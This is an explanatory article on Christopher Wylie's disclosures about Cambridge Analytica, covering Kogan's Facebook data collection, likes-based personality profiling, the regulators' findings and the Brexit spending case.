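# Christopher Wylie's Disclosures about Cambridge Analytica

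## Who is Christopher Wylie, and how did his account become public in March 2018?

Christopher Wylie (born 1989) is a British-Canadian data consultant who worked from 2013 to 2014 for SCL Group, a British contractor that ran information campaigns for armed forces and election campaigns for politicians. In March 2018 he told the Observer, its sister paper the Guardian and the New York Times that SCL and its American brand, Cambridge Analytica, had taken data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles to build psychological profiles of American voters. Cambridge Analytica had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, which largely explains the attention the story received. The firm closed less than seven weeks after the story was published.

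Wylie is the main public source for SCL's inner workings in those years. The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) records his first long testimony, given on 27 March to its inquiry into disinformation. He followed it with a *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, dated 16 May, and with sworn evidence to Canadian MPs on 29 May. He supported parts of his account with contracts, invoices and emails, but much of the rest depends on his word alone.

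### Political data work in Canada and Britain

Wylie started in Canadian politics as a teenager. Between 2007 and 2009 he worked for the office of the Leader of the Opposition, under the Liberals Stéphane Dion and then Michael Ignatieff. He described the job as mostly infrastructure when he testified to Canada's Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2018). He said the Liberal caucus had no coherent system for handling constituents' casework, and the Conservatives were well ahead in collecting data on voters.

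A former senior Liberal gave a different account in a report carried by rdnewsnow. Speaking anonymously, this person said that Wylie was already working out how politicians could exploit social media data, that party officials found the idea too invasive, and that this was a major reason they did not renew his contract in 2009. When a Conservative MP asked him about this, Wylie said it was "news to me" and that he did not believe it. Several other senior Liberals of the period told CFJC Today that they barely remembered him, if at all. An anonymous recollection that surfaced only after the scandal broke is weak evidence, but if it is right, Wylie's interest in harvested social data predates his job at SCL by some years.

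In 2008 he also volunteered on Barack Obama's presidential campaign, where he learned about microtargeting, which means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. People disagree about how senior his role was. He moved to London in 2010 to study law, and by 2012 he was working on voter targeting for the Liberal Democrats, then the junior party in Britain's governing coalition.

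### SCL and its American brand

A contact from that British political work introduced him to SCL, which he joined in June 2013 (he told the Canadian committee it was July). SCL was a group of companies with the same shareholders and directors. Wylie said the defence company was the largest when he arrived, and that SCL Elections was a much smaller consultancy that worked mainly in developing countries. The defence side had standing with the British state. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Parent Worked For Ministry Of Defence* quoted papers supplied by Wylie that credited SCL with "routine access to UK secret information".

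Wylie says SCL hired him as research director, partly because his predecessor had died in Kenya and partly because the firm had no data of its own and was falling behind technically. That title is disputed. Julian Malins, a barrister whom Cambridge Analytica later hired to investigate, reported that Wylie's contract made him a part-time intern on a student visa, limited to 19 hours a week. The contract is better evidence of the terms on which he was hired than of the work he went on to do.

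Alexander Nix ran SCL's elections business and became Cambridge Analytica's chief executive. Wylie described him to MPs as a salesman with no background in psychology, technology or politics. Robert Mercer, an American hedge-fund billionaire and Republican donor, funded SCL's American venture. Steve Bannon, who later ran Trump's 2016 campaign and served in the White House, became Cambridge Analytica's vice president, and Wylie says Mercer installed him to manage the company day to day.

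Wylie told the DCMS Committee that Cambridge Analytica was "more of a concept or a brand" than a working company, because it had no employees. The arrangement, as he laid it out, went like this:

1. Mercer became the majority shareholder of a new American company, Cambridge Analytica, and SCL Elections took a minority stake.
2. SCL assigned its intellectual property to Cambridge Analytica.
3. Cambridge Analytica licensed the same property back to SCL Elections.
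4. A further contract guaranteed SCL all of Cambridge Analytica's work. An American client signed with Cambridge Analytica, and SCL staff in London did the job.

He gave several reasons for this. American law restricts what foreigners may do in elections, so an American company was useful. Mercer's lawyers also worried about how it would look to buy a British military contractor for use in American campaigns, and about the history of some of SCL's shareholders and past projects. In his Senate statement, Wylie said he learned only later of another advantage, which was that money Mercer put into the firm's research would count as investment and so would not necessarily be a declarable campaign contribution, even if the research ended up serving a candidate. He also said that Bannon had received a legal memorandum warning about the use of foreign citizens in American elections, but that the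 firm sent them to work inside campaigns anyway. This account of the motives rests largely on Wylie's recollection, and partly on what others told him at the time.

According to Wylie, Bannon proposed the name "Cambridge Analytica". Nix usually promoted the firm by mentioning its Mayfair address and his education at Eton, but he noticed that Bannon was more impressed by the University of Cambridge. SCL therefore set up a fake office in Cambridge for Bannon's visits, and Bannon suggested the name because he thought he was dealing with an academic organisation. The firm had no formal tie to the university, although it worked with individual academics in the psychology department.

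Wylie also brought in a Canadian offshoot. In the autumn of 2013 he approached Jeff Silvester, whom he knew from earlier political work, and Zack Massingham. Neither wanted to move a young family to London, so they founded their own company, AggregateIQ, in Canada. AggregateIQ signed over to SCL the work it did for SCL, whose staff lists showed AggregateIQ's people under "SCL Canada". AggregateIQ maintains that it has never been part of SCL or Cambridge Analytica. Wylie conceded to MPs that this was "technically true" but called it weasel words, because he didn't think share ownership was what mattered.

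Wylie told the DCMS Committee that in July 2014 he informed Nix that he no longer wanted to work at Cambridge Analytica, and that he then scaled down his work until the American midterm elections that November. He gave the Canadian committee a consistent finishing date, the end of October or November 2014. He had therefore left well before the firm worked for Trump's campaign, and he told the Canadian committee that he could not say which data the campaign had used.

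### From the Cruz story to the whistleblower

Harry Davies first reported on the Facebook data in the Guardian in December 2015, without Wylie's involvement. He wrote that Cambridge Analytica was working for Senator Ted Cruz, a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, using data taken from millions of Facebook users without their consent. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a data-rights campaigner who testified beside Wylie in London, said Davies had known for some time that data was leaving Facebook improperly but could not tell where it was going until a tip connected Cruz with the firm.

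The data had come from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, whose company Global Science Research (GSR) collected it through a personality quiz app under contract to SCL. In Facebook's account, *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018), the company learned in 2015 that Kogan had passed data to others against its rules. It removed the app and demanded that everyone who held the data certify that they had destroyed it, which Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Wylie all did. Wylie was included because Kogan had also given data to Eunoia Technologies, the company Wylie co-founded on leaving SCL.

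Wylie's account is less flattering to Facebook. He said the letter asking him about the data arrived in August 2016, about eight months after the Guardian's report and the same month Cambridge Analytica officially joined the Trump campaign. He suspected that Facebook cared more about appearances than about the data, and said it made no effort to recover or delete anything in his possession until he went public. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later ruled that Facebook had not done enough after December 2015 to ensure that those who still held the data handled it properly, according to Professional Security.

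By then Wylie had a legal reason to keep quiet. Soon after he left, SCL's lawyers made complaints against him over Eunoia, and he signed an undertaking of confidentiality on top of his existing non-disclosure agreement. He told MPs that Mercer could sue him "into oblivion" if he broke it. He gave this as his main reason for taking so long to come forward. He also said that he did not grasp the effect of his work until he watched the 2016 election. He described this realisation as gradual, and said that Trump's victory made it "click" but was not the only cause.

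Wylie began talking to Carole Cadwalladr, who was investigating Cambridge Analytica for the Observer and the Guardian, shortly after Trump's inauguration in January 2017. That spring he was one of her key sources but stayed anonymous while they looked for a way he could legally come forward. Her May 2017 article relied heavily on him as an unnamed source and also named him as the person who had brought data and microtargeting to the firm. Wylie told MPs that she had spoken to 12 or 15 others, who would not let their names be used even in March 2018 because they feared Nix, Bannon and Mercer.

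The New York Times and Channel 4 News, a British television programme, joined the investigation later. Wylie also went to the authorities before he went public ("months before", according to his Senate statement) and helped the ICO start its inquiry. This mattered afterwards because he could say that he had already given his evidence to a regulator. On 26 March 2018 the Information Commissioner confirmed to him in writing that he was not a subject of her investigation.

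### Publication and the Facebook ban

Wylie says the strongest legal resistance came from Facebook, not Cambridge Analytica. He says the company threatened to sue the Guardian and sent him what he called aggressive legal notices. He had offered to help, and a Facebook vice president had told his lawyer that the company would welcome working together. On the evening of Friday 16 March, Facebook announced that it was suspending SCL, Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Wylie from its platform. Grewal wrote that Facebook had received reports "several days ago" that some of the data still existed despite the certificates. Morris (2018), writing in Fortune the next morning, thought the announcement looked timed to come out before the newspapers' stories.

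Wylie called the ban a bungled attempt to recast Facebook as the victim. He also lost his Instagram account. The British culture secretary called the company's treatment of him "outrageous" in Parliament. Facebook had grounds to suspend him, because he had received Kogan's data and certified that it was deleted. But it had known since 2015 that he had received the data, and it suspended him only when the story was about to appear.

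The Observer and The New York Times published their reports on Saturday 17 March. The Observer relied on Wylie as a named source. As summarised in the Oman Observer's *Trump consultants harvested data from 50m Facebook users*, The Observer's report put the number of harvested profiles at more than 50 million, equal to about a third of Facebook's active users in North America and almost a quarter of potential US voters. It quoted Wylie saying that Cambridge Analytica had built models to target people's "inner demons". The New York Times drew on half a dozen former employees and contractors, as well as the firm's emails and documents, and reported that the firm still held most or all of the data. According to Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica harvested 50 million Facebook users' data for Trump campaign*, about 30 million of the profiles contained enough information to match the person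 to other records and build a psychographic profile, an estimate of personality or attitudes used to choose which message to show.

Wylie told MPs that the press had used 50 million because it was the safest figure the documents supported, and that he remembered a much higher one. His papers included invoices, emails, figures on how well the profiles matched other records, and a contract signed by Kogan and Nix that referred to an app collecting data from Facebook users and their friends. The DCMS Committee published a selection on 29 March. Firstpost's *British lawmakers publish written evidence by Cambridge Analytica whistleblower Christopher Wylie* (2018) reported Cambridge Analytica's reply that the documents did not support his testimony.

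Nix had told the same committee on 27 February that GSR had supplied no data. In its response to the March stories, however, Cambridge Analytica conceded that it had contracted with GSR and received data from it, KQED reported, though the firm denied any wrongdoing. On the Saturday, Grewal updated his post for Facebook to call the claim of a data breach "completely false", saying that everyone involved had consented and nobody had broken into any system. His post gave the number of people who had downloaded Kogan's app, about 270,000, but not the number of their friends.

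### The film and the firm's closure

Between November 2017 and January 2018, a Channel 4 News reporter posed as a fixer for a wealthy client who wanted to get candidates elected in Sri Lanka, and secretly filmed the firm's executives in London hotels. Channel 4 News' *Revealed* (2018), broadcast on 19 March, showed Nix suggesting that the firm could film an opponent accepting a bribe, or "send some girls around to the candidate's house". Mark Turnbull, a managing director, explained how to feed damaging material into "the bloodstream of the internet" so that nobody would recognise it as propaganda.

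Cambridge Analytica denied using entrapment or bribes and said its staff routinely drew out prospective clients to uncover unethical intentions. It also called the reports deceptively edited, according to WHYY's *In hidden-camera exposé, Cambridge Analytica executives boast of role in Trump win*. The footage is good evidence of how Nix was prepared to sell the company, but much weaker evidence of what the company did. The Press Herald pointed out that the broadcast included no evidence that the firm had used such methods for Trump. Still, the footage did damage that Wylie's documents could not have done alone, because viewers could watch the chief executive offer these methods himself.

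The board suspended Nix on 20 March. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, acknowledged a breach of trust between the company and its users. On the evening of 23 March a High Court judge granted the ICO a warrant, and its officers searched Cambridge Analytica's London offices into the night. On 4 April Facebook said up to 87 million people were affected, well above the newspapers' figure and in line with the number Wylie had told MPs he remembered.

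Wylie had also told them that he did not think SCL should remain in business. On 2 May, five weeks after that hearing, Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections announced that they were shutting down and starting insolvency proceedings. They still denied wrongdoing and blamed press coverage for driving away their customers.

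## What did Wylie say the operation did, and how was it meant to work?

Project Ripon was the firm's programme to build psychological profiles of American voters, partly from Facebook data, so that campaigns could tailor their messages to different types of people. In his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wylie said that it ran between 2013 and 2015 and cost several million dollars, and that Bannon oversaw it. SCL paid Americans to take a personality survey and log in to Facebook through Kogan's app, which collected their page likes and data about their friends. A statistical model linked likes to survey answers, then estimated the personalities of the friends, who had not taken the survey. GSR matched the estimates to voter records, and SCL planned to use the result to decide who would see which message.

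Two other accounts cover the same ground. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, brought a case against Cambridge Analytica in 2019, and Commissioner Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* describes the contract and the method in detail. The bankrupt firm never answered the complaint, so the FTC accepted uncontested facts. Kogan (2018), who had a reputation to defend, gave MPs his version in April in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, and repeated much of it to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018). All three accounts agree closely on how the collection worked, but they differ on what SCL received and how much the scores were worth.

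### The Cambridge research

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five scores, the Big Five: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel threatened). Researchers usually measure these with a questionnaire. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel tried to estimate them from Facebook likes instead. More than 58,000 volunteers supplied their likes, details about themselves and the results of psychological tests.

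The likes make up a very large table, with a row for each person and a column for each thing that people could like. A cell holds 1 if the person liked it and 0 if not. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a table covering 55,000 likes, which the researchers condensed by singular value decomposition, a technique that picks out sets of likes that tend to occur together. Each person's row of ones and zeros became just 100 numbers. Regression then found how much weight to give each number so that the total came as close as possible to the questionnaire score:

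predicted score = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b₁₀₀c₁₀₀

Here c₁ to c₁₀₀ are one person's condensed numbers, and the b's are weights that are the same for everyone. Each c is itself a weighted sum of likes, so the formula in effect gives every page a weight and adds up the weights of the pages a person has liked. Once researchers have the weights, they can score people who have never answered a question.

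A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, here on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that the 2013 study's correlations between predicted and measured personality ranged from 0.29 to 0.43 across the five traits. Later work found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, who pooled studies of several kinds of social media data and found correlations of 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness.

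With a correlation of 0.4, the predictions account for only 16% of the variation in measured scores (0.4 squared is 0.16), so a prediction about a single person is imprecise. For example, neuroticism might be measured on a scale where the average score is 50 and about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60. Suppose someone's likes produce a higher prediction for neuroticism than about five people in six would get. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best estimate of this person's measured score is only 54. Of people with the same prediction, 95% will score between 36 and 72, and about two in three will score above average.

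That is a poor basis for judging one voter. Over a list of 100,000 such voters, though, the average would be near 54, and a campaign that buys advertising in bulk might find even this small shift useful. In his Senate statement, Wylie responded to doubts about whether profiling works by citing peer-reviewed papers and a Facebook patent application on inferring users' personalities. That literature does support the claim that likes carry information about personality, but whether a message chosen by personality changes a vote is a separate question.

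### How SCL came to work with Kogan

SCL had already tried something similar in Trinidad. Wylie told the DCMS Committee that the project there was mostly a "data harvest". He said the firm used it as a precursor to Ripon, to see how much data it could collect and whether it could use that data to profile people.

Wylie said SCL was already consulting several Cambridge academics and met Kogan through them, without either side seeking the other out. Kogan says a PhD student introduced him to the firm in February 2014. He says Wylie first wanted to acquire myPersonality, a large set of Facebook and personality data that Stillwell had collected. Stillwell considered it for a few months, then refused because he had told his users the data was for academic purposes. Kogan, Stillwell and Kosinski next proposed making personality predictions for SCL, but the plan failed over money. Kogan and Wylie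 both give the price as $500,000. Wylie said Kosinski had also asked for half the royalties, and gave MPs the email. Kogan then offered to do the work if SCL covered the costs, leaving any commercial deal for later.

Wylie told MPs that SCL worked with "a lot of professors" at the University of Cambridge, particularly in the psychology department and the Psychometrics Centre, where Kosinski was deputy director. The centre's *Statement on politics* denies that the centre ever worked with SCL, Cambridge Analytica or GSR. The evidence supports a failed negotiation with two of the centre's researchers, but not the working relationship that Wylie's phrase suggests.

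Kogan also had an existing Facebook app, which he had registered for his university laboratory. Facebook let outside developers collect data through a programming interface, and the version then in use gave apps access to their users' friends as well. In April 2014 Facebook announced a new version that would end this access, immediately for new apps and a year later for existing ones. Phillips found that having an existing app made Kogan an appealing partner for the firm.

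Kogan set up GSR on 29 May 2014, and on 4 June it signed a contract with SCL Elections. Wylie had told MPs from memory that they signed in the first week of June, so he had the timing right. The contract, as Phillips summarises it, required GSR to do three things:

1. collect Facebook data from app users and their friends in 11 American states;
2. produce personality scores for them;
3. match the profiles to voter records that SCL supplied, and send the matched records back with the scores.

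GSR kept the original data and licensed it to SCL. Its fee was £3.14 ("pi pounds", as Wylie put it), because a valid contract needs some payment. SCL paid much larger sums directly to the companies that recruited survey-takers. Kogan puts these payments at about $800,000, Phillips puts the costs of the app and the analysis at more than $500,000, and Wylie has spoken of roughly $1 million. Wylie thought the arrangement attractive for an academic, since Kogan could keep the data for research without the paperwork that comes with a grant.

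### Collecting the data

Wylie described a test run in late May with 10,000 people who joined the app. The firm wanted to know whether Kogan could collect data as fast as he had promised, and whether it could match a Facebook profile to the electoral register. A campaign has little use for John Smith's profile if it can't tell which John Smith he is. The test went well, and the main collection ran through the summer and finished in September.

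Qualtrics, an American survey company, recruited participants in four waves and paid them a few dollars each. Kogan puts the number at between 200,000 and 300,000, which fits his other figures, since $800,000 would pay for about 200,000 to 267,000 people at three or four dollars each. The questions changed from wave to wave. Besides the Big Five, they covered political enthusiasm, party loyalty, how often people voted and their views on controversial issues. SCL and Cambridge Analytica added some questions, including several on national security, which interested one of their American clients.

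During the survey, the app asked participants for access to their Facebook data. About half refused at first. The firm and Kogan then added an assurance that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, according to Phillips, because the app collected each participant's Facebook user ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile. The app also collected the IDs, names, genders, birth dates, cities and page likes of participants' friends, who had never seen the survey, unless the friends' privacy settings hid this information from the participant.

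Kogan defended the collection by quoting the app's terms of service, which the login page linked to. The terms mentioned names and covered data about the participant's "network". But they contradicted the assurance inside the survey, and Kogan told senators that Facebook let people sign up to apps without having to see the terms.

Press reports usually call the app "This Is Your Digital Life", and the FTC treats this as another name for the same app. Kogan says the name belongs to a later version, a free personality quiz that only a few hundred people used and whose data never went to SCL. If he is right, nearly all the app's users were paid to take a survey, and the usual account of Facebook users idly taking a quiz is wrong.

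Wylie took part in planning this work and could support his account with documents, but he learned other details second-hand. He said that Facebook slowed the app down for a few days around July 2014, and that Kogan told him he had discussed the problem with Facebook's engineers. If so, someone at Facebook knew about the app's heavy use of data well over a year before the Guardian's first report. Wylie cautioned that he had not been part of those conversations and did not know whether Kogan's account was entirely true.

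### From likes to a voter's profile

Kogan used the participants' likes and survey answers to train his model, then applied it to the friends. The FTC's *Complaint* (2019) says that earlier research by others at Cambridge inspired this method. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model starts everyone at 50 for neuroticism, adds 4 for liking a page about burglar alarms, adds 3 for a series of horror films and subtracts 2 for a hiking club. An invented voter, Dana, has liked all three pages:

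50 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 55

Dana has never taken the survey, but a cousin has. GSR searches the voter file for Dana's name, birth date and city, and finds a registered voter who did not vote in the last midterm election. A campaign that wants to talk about crime could show Dana an advertisement about a break-in and show a calmer neighbour one about the police budget. Kogan generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score, so Dana's score would have come with a low confidence rating.

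Kogan told MPs that the actual scores were "highly inaccurate". He estimated that they were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. He wrote that they did better than a random guess but worse than assuming that everyone is average. A score that correlates with the trait at 0.4 can fit that description. If the predicted and true scores both have a variance of 1, the average squared error is 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between them. Random guessing gives an error of 2, a correlation of 0.4 gives 1.2, and assuming that everyone is average gives 1. Scores with that correlation would still rank people better than chance, and a campaign deciding whom to contact needs a ranking.

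Kogan had an interest in making his product look harmless, and Wylie's story was more alarming if the product worked. According to Phillips, SCL told Kogan at the time that its clients' feedback was very positive and asked about further projects. SCL was selling the product, so its report proves little about accuracy, but it is hard to reconcile with Nix's statement to MPs in 2018 that GSR's research was "fruitless".

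### Why the numbers differ

The published figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000–270,000 | App users in the United States | Phillips |
| About 30 million | Personality profiles that GSR passed to SCL | Kogan |
| More than 50 million | Harvested profiles, in the first newspaper reports | Documents that Wylie supplied |
| 50–65 million | Friends whose data the app took | Phillips |
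| Up to 87 million | People whose data may have been shared | Facebook |

Facebook's figure and Kogan's could both be right. Facebook gave a maximum, as "up to" indicates, while the newspapers had printed a cautious minimum. Kogan's figure covers only what GSR delivered. SCL wanted American voters, so it had little use for friends who lived abroad or listed no home town, and the model could predict little about people with few likes. Phillips likewise counts at least 30 million identifiable Americans among the friends.

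The survey yielded so many profiles because the app also collected data on its users' friends. Dividing 87 million by 270,000 gives about 320 profiles for each app user. AdExchanger, a trade publication, later put the number of users at around 300,000, which lowers the ratio to 290. The FTC's ranges give between 185 and 260. Many participants must have had more friends than these averages suggest, because someone who was friends with two participants is counted only once. On Kogan's figures, the survey payments came to less than three cents for each profile SCL received.

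Kogan and the FTC also disagree about what came with the profiles. Kogan says GSR gave SCL names, birth dates, locations, gender and scores, and later a list of who was friends with whom. He says it also told SCL whether each person had liked any of about 500 pages that SCL chose, data he puts at 4% of each friend's likes. He denies that GSR ever gave SCL the full set of likes, but says Eunoia, Wylie's company, did receive it. But Phillips found that in 2015 GSR handed over the Facebook data it had used to train the model. If that is correct, SCL could have rebuilt the model itself.

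Wylie told MPs that deleting the original files would not have undone the work. He compared the firm's models to an English translation of a French book, which looks different but conveys the same information. He told senators that staff emailed unencrypted files on hundreds of thousands of Americans, and that employees of Palantir, a data contractor to American intelligence agencies, helped to build the models. Palantir denies any formal relationship with Cambridge Analytica and says this work was done in a "personal capacity".

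### What the profiles were for

Wylie attributed the operation's political purpose to Bannon. In his Senate statement, he said Bannon believed that politics follows from culture, which Wylie called the Breitbart Doctrine, and so saw cultural warfare as the way to bring about lasting change in America. According to Wylie, Bannon hired a military contractor because he wanted "an arsenal of informational weapons" to use on the American population. Wylie worked with Bannon, so his impression deserves some weight, but he states Bannon's motives as fact without saying whether Bannon told him about them or he inferred them.

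Wylie told senators that the firm looked for "mental and emotional vulnerabilities" in small groups of Americans and targeted them with information that would bring out neuroticism, paranoia and racial bias. When MPs asked for an example, he described a person who scores high on both openness and neuroticism, and who would therefore entertain an odd idea and keep clicking on it out of anxiety. The firm could find such people in its data, he said, and surround them online with stories that the television news did not carry, such as a rumour that Barack Obama had moved troops into Texas because he planned to stay for a third term. They would begin to wonder why the mainstream media was not reporting these stories, and could then start a wider trend.

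When asked, Wylie agreed that the firm routinely used this tactic, and said that much of its research was about "how far can we go with certain types of people". He offered the Texas rumour as an illustration and did not claim that the firm had spread it. He also did not claim much direct experience of American campaigns, and told senators that he had never worked directly in any campaign the firm supported. For his most serious allegations, including voter suppression, he relied on documents he had seen and on what others had told him.

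The timing of Wylie's departure also limited what he knew. Kogan says GSR delivered the data for the first 11 states in late 2014, about when Wylie finished at SCL. The other 39 states followed in 2015, after a second agreement for which SCL paid £230,000. Wylie was therefore well placed to explain how the firm built its profiles, but much less able to say what campaigns did with them.

The software meant to put the scores to use was also called Ripon. AggregateIQ built it, and Wylie said it combined the models with the tools for placing advertisements. He said that on some of its projects he had seen 5% to 7% of people take an action such as donating or signing up, compared with the 1% or 2% he considered normal for online advertising. He didn't compare these results with those of the same advertisements targeted without personality scores, so the figures don't measure what the profiling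 added.

Wylie's Senate statement also says that in 2014 Cambridge Analytica used focus groups, message tests and polls to study American views of Vladimir Putin's leadership and of Russian expansion in Eastern Europe, and that Putin was the only foreign leader it tested. Wylie is often credited with the claim that the firm tested the idea of a border wall and the phrase "drain the swamp" that same year, well before Trump campaigned on them. Neither theme appears in his March 2018 evidence to MPs or in his written statement to the Senate. Even if the tests took place, they would show that the firm had found an audience for these ideas early, not that Trump got them from its research.

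## Which of his claims were confirmed, and which were not?

Regulators in Britain and the United States confirmed most of what Wylie said about how the firm obtained its data. They found less evidence for his claims about the firm's power, and none tried to establish whether the data had changed an election result.

The ICO gathered the most evidence and gave its last findings in a letter from the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, to the DCMS Committee (ICO, 2020). Her staff had examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to work out how SCL processed its data. However, some devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. Where Denham reported finding no evidence of something, that is substantial but not conclusive evidence against it.

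### Taking the data without consent

Wylie's central claim was that Kogan's app took data from millions of people without their consent, and that the firm used the data for politics. The ICO's reconstruction supports him. Denham's staff found what appeared to be samples of Kogan's data at several stages of processing. They also traced how the data had been combined with SCL's records on about 30 million voters, the number Kogan had given.

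In December 2019 the FTC ruled that the assurance in the survey had deceived the app's users. The ruling was narrower than Wylie's complaint because it did not cover the users' friends, who made up nearly all of those affected but had received no assurance.

The FTC (2019) ordered the firm to delete the data and everything it had made from it. Nix and Kogan accepted similar terms in their own settlements, which Phillips noted also required them to destroy algorithms derived from the data. These terms address Wylie's warning to MPs that deleting the original files would leave the models intact.

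Facebook settled with the FTC for $5 billion over charges that it had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. The ICO fined it £500,000, then the legal maximum, for giving app developers access to people's data without clear enough consent. Facebook appealed, then settled and paid in November 2019 without admitting liability. Because both cases settled, the evidence was never tested at a full hearing.

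Denham's letter also bears on what Facebook knew. On 6 May 2014 Kogan asked the company to let his app keep its extended access to data after May 2015, for research. Facebook refused because this would have breached its terms, but it left the app running for the remaining year. Kogan collected all the data for SCL during that time.

The evidence also supports Wylie's claim that data survived the deletion certificates. SCL staff searched their servers for Kogan's data in early 2016 and deleted what they found. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed a certificate that all of it was gone, they were still removing more from linked databases and backups, including a database called "kogan_import". The ICO later found data in several people's Gmail accounts, and evidence that it had reached the University of Toronto. The ICO could not always tell whether this data came from Kogan's app.

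### How powerful the profiles were

Wylie also presented the profiles as a psychological weapon, but the evidence for this claim is much weaker. Denham found that SCL's data scientists mostly used free, widely available software and tried one model after another to see which predicted best. She considered this ordinary practice and saw no proprietary technology in it. Ordinary methods can still work, so her finding counts more against the firm's sales claims than against Wylie.

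The accuracy of the predictions is a more serious problem. SCL's models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but Denham thought their accuracy for other people was "likely much lower". Other people are the fairer test, because a model can partly memorise the data it was built from. Denham gave no figure, but her view is consistent with Kogan's evidence that the scores were highly inaccurate. In internal messages, some SCL staff also doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public.

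SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO recovered a partial inventory from September 2015, which included these sets:

| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer data from DataTrust, a Republican data company | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 500 | 160 million |
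| Voter files | 50 | 160 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

Even a person who appeared in all five sets would have had only 4,130 data points, and no set covered more than 160 million people. Denham thought the advertised figure might be an exaggeration. The inventory's 570 data points on likes also help settle an earlier disagreement, since that number is close to the 500 or so chosen pages Kogan said he had reported on, and far smaller than the number of pages people had liked. Most of what SCL knew about a typical voter came from commercial data that any campaign could buy.

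Denham could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used GSR's data. Trump's campaign said it had relied on voter data from the Republican National Committee. Brad Parscale, who ran the campaign's digital operation, told CBS's 60 Minutes in October 2017 that he had not used Cambridge Analytica's psychographic methods and did not think they worked. The campaign nevertheless paid the firm about $5.9 million. Denham found evidence suggesting that SCL had applied similar models, including predicted personality traits, to the Republican committee's data. A campaign that relied on the party's voter file could therefore have received personality scores with it, but the ICO did not establish that Trump's campaign did.

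The best-known evidence that this kind of targeting works comes from three field experiments that Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published in 2017, using Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used likes to find audiences high or low in extraversion or openness, then showed them advertisements written either for their own personality type or for the opposite one. The matching advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. Purchases were very rare, however, with only 390 among about 3.1 million people in the experiment with a beauty retailer. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not randomly assigned the advertisements within each audience. Its system looks for people likely to respond, so the two versions may have reached different kinds of people, which could explain some of the difference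 in sales.

In much larger experiments, published in Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one percentage point to the change in that person's views. Extra training in persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. The experiments tested conversations rather than advertisements, and they did not test SCL's scores. But if fitting an argument to the person adds so little when a model can talk with them at length, SCL's rough personality estimates seem unlikely to have added much more.

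### The Brexit referendum

Wylie told MPs in March 2018 that AggregateIQ had played a very significant role in Leave's victory in the 2016 referendum, and that the result might have been different without what he called cheating. Two British regulators examined these claims, with the ICO investigating the use of personal data and the Electoral Commission investigating campaign spending.

The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the referendum beyond some early enquiries about data held by UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union. The company did a limited analysis of UKIP's membership list for Leave.EU, one of the campaign groups. The data SCL received from GSR covered American voters, so it could not have played a part. Denham found signs that in 2014 SCL and GSR had intended to profile British voters in the same way, but they seem not to have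 carried out the plan.

Byline Times (2020) complained that pro-Brexit figures were using the letter to suggest that nobody had done anything wrong. It called the letter limited in scope, which is fair, since the ICO does not regulate campaign spending. It also wrote that informed people had never alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns. That is too generous, because Cadwalladr's widely read article of May 2017 had raised that possibility.

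AggregateIQ did work on the referendum. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, gave it personal data, and AggregateIQ used Facebook's standard tools to find similar people on the site. Facebook at first told the ICO that Vote Leave and BeLeave, a smaller youth campaign, had used three of the same audiences. AggregateIQ blamed a junior employee's mistake, which was corrected the next day. The ICO found no evidence that the campaigns had otherwise shared data.

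Wylie's claims about AggregateIQ's ties to SCL were better supported. The ICO found a "very close relationship" between the companies, including evidence that SCL had paid Facebook directly for AggregateIQ's advertising. The DCMS Committee concluded in its final report on disinformation, published in February 2019, that the two companies' relationship went beyond an ordinary contract and that they had exchanged data. Silvester replied that SCL had asked him and his partner to set up "SCL Canada" and that they had declined.

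The Electoral Commission's finding is the strongest support for the word "cheating". In July 2018 it fined Vote Leave £61,000 for breaking electoral law. BeLeave had spent more than £675,000 with AggregateIQ under a common plan with Vote Leave, which should have counted the money as its own. Doing so put Vote Leave almost £500,000 over its £7 million limit. Vote Leave denied wrongdoing but dropped its appeal in March 2019. (It also paid the ICO £40,000, in a separate case about unsolicited text messages.)

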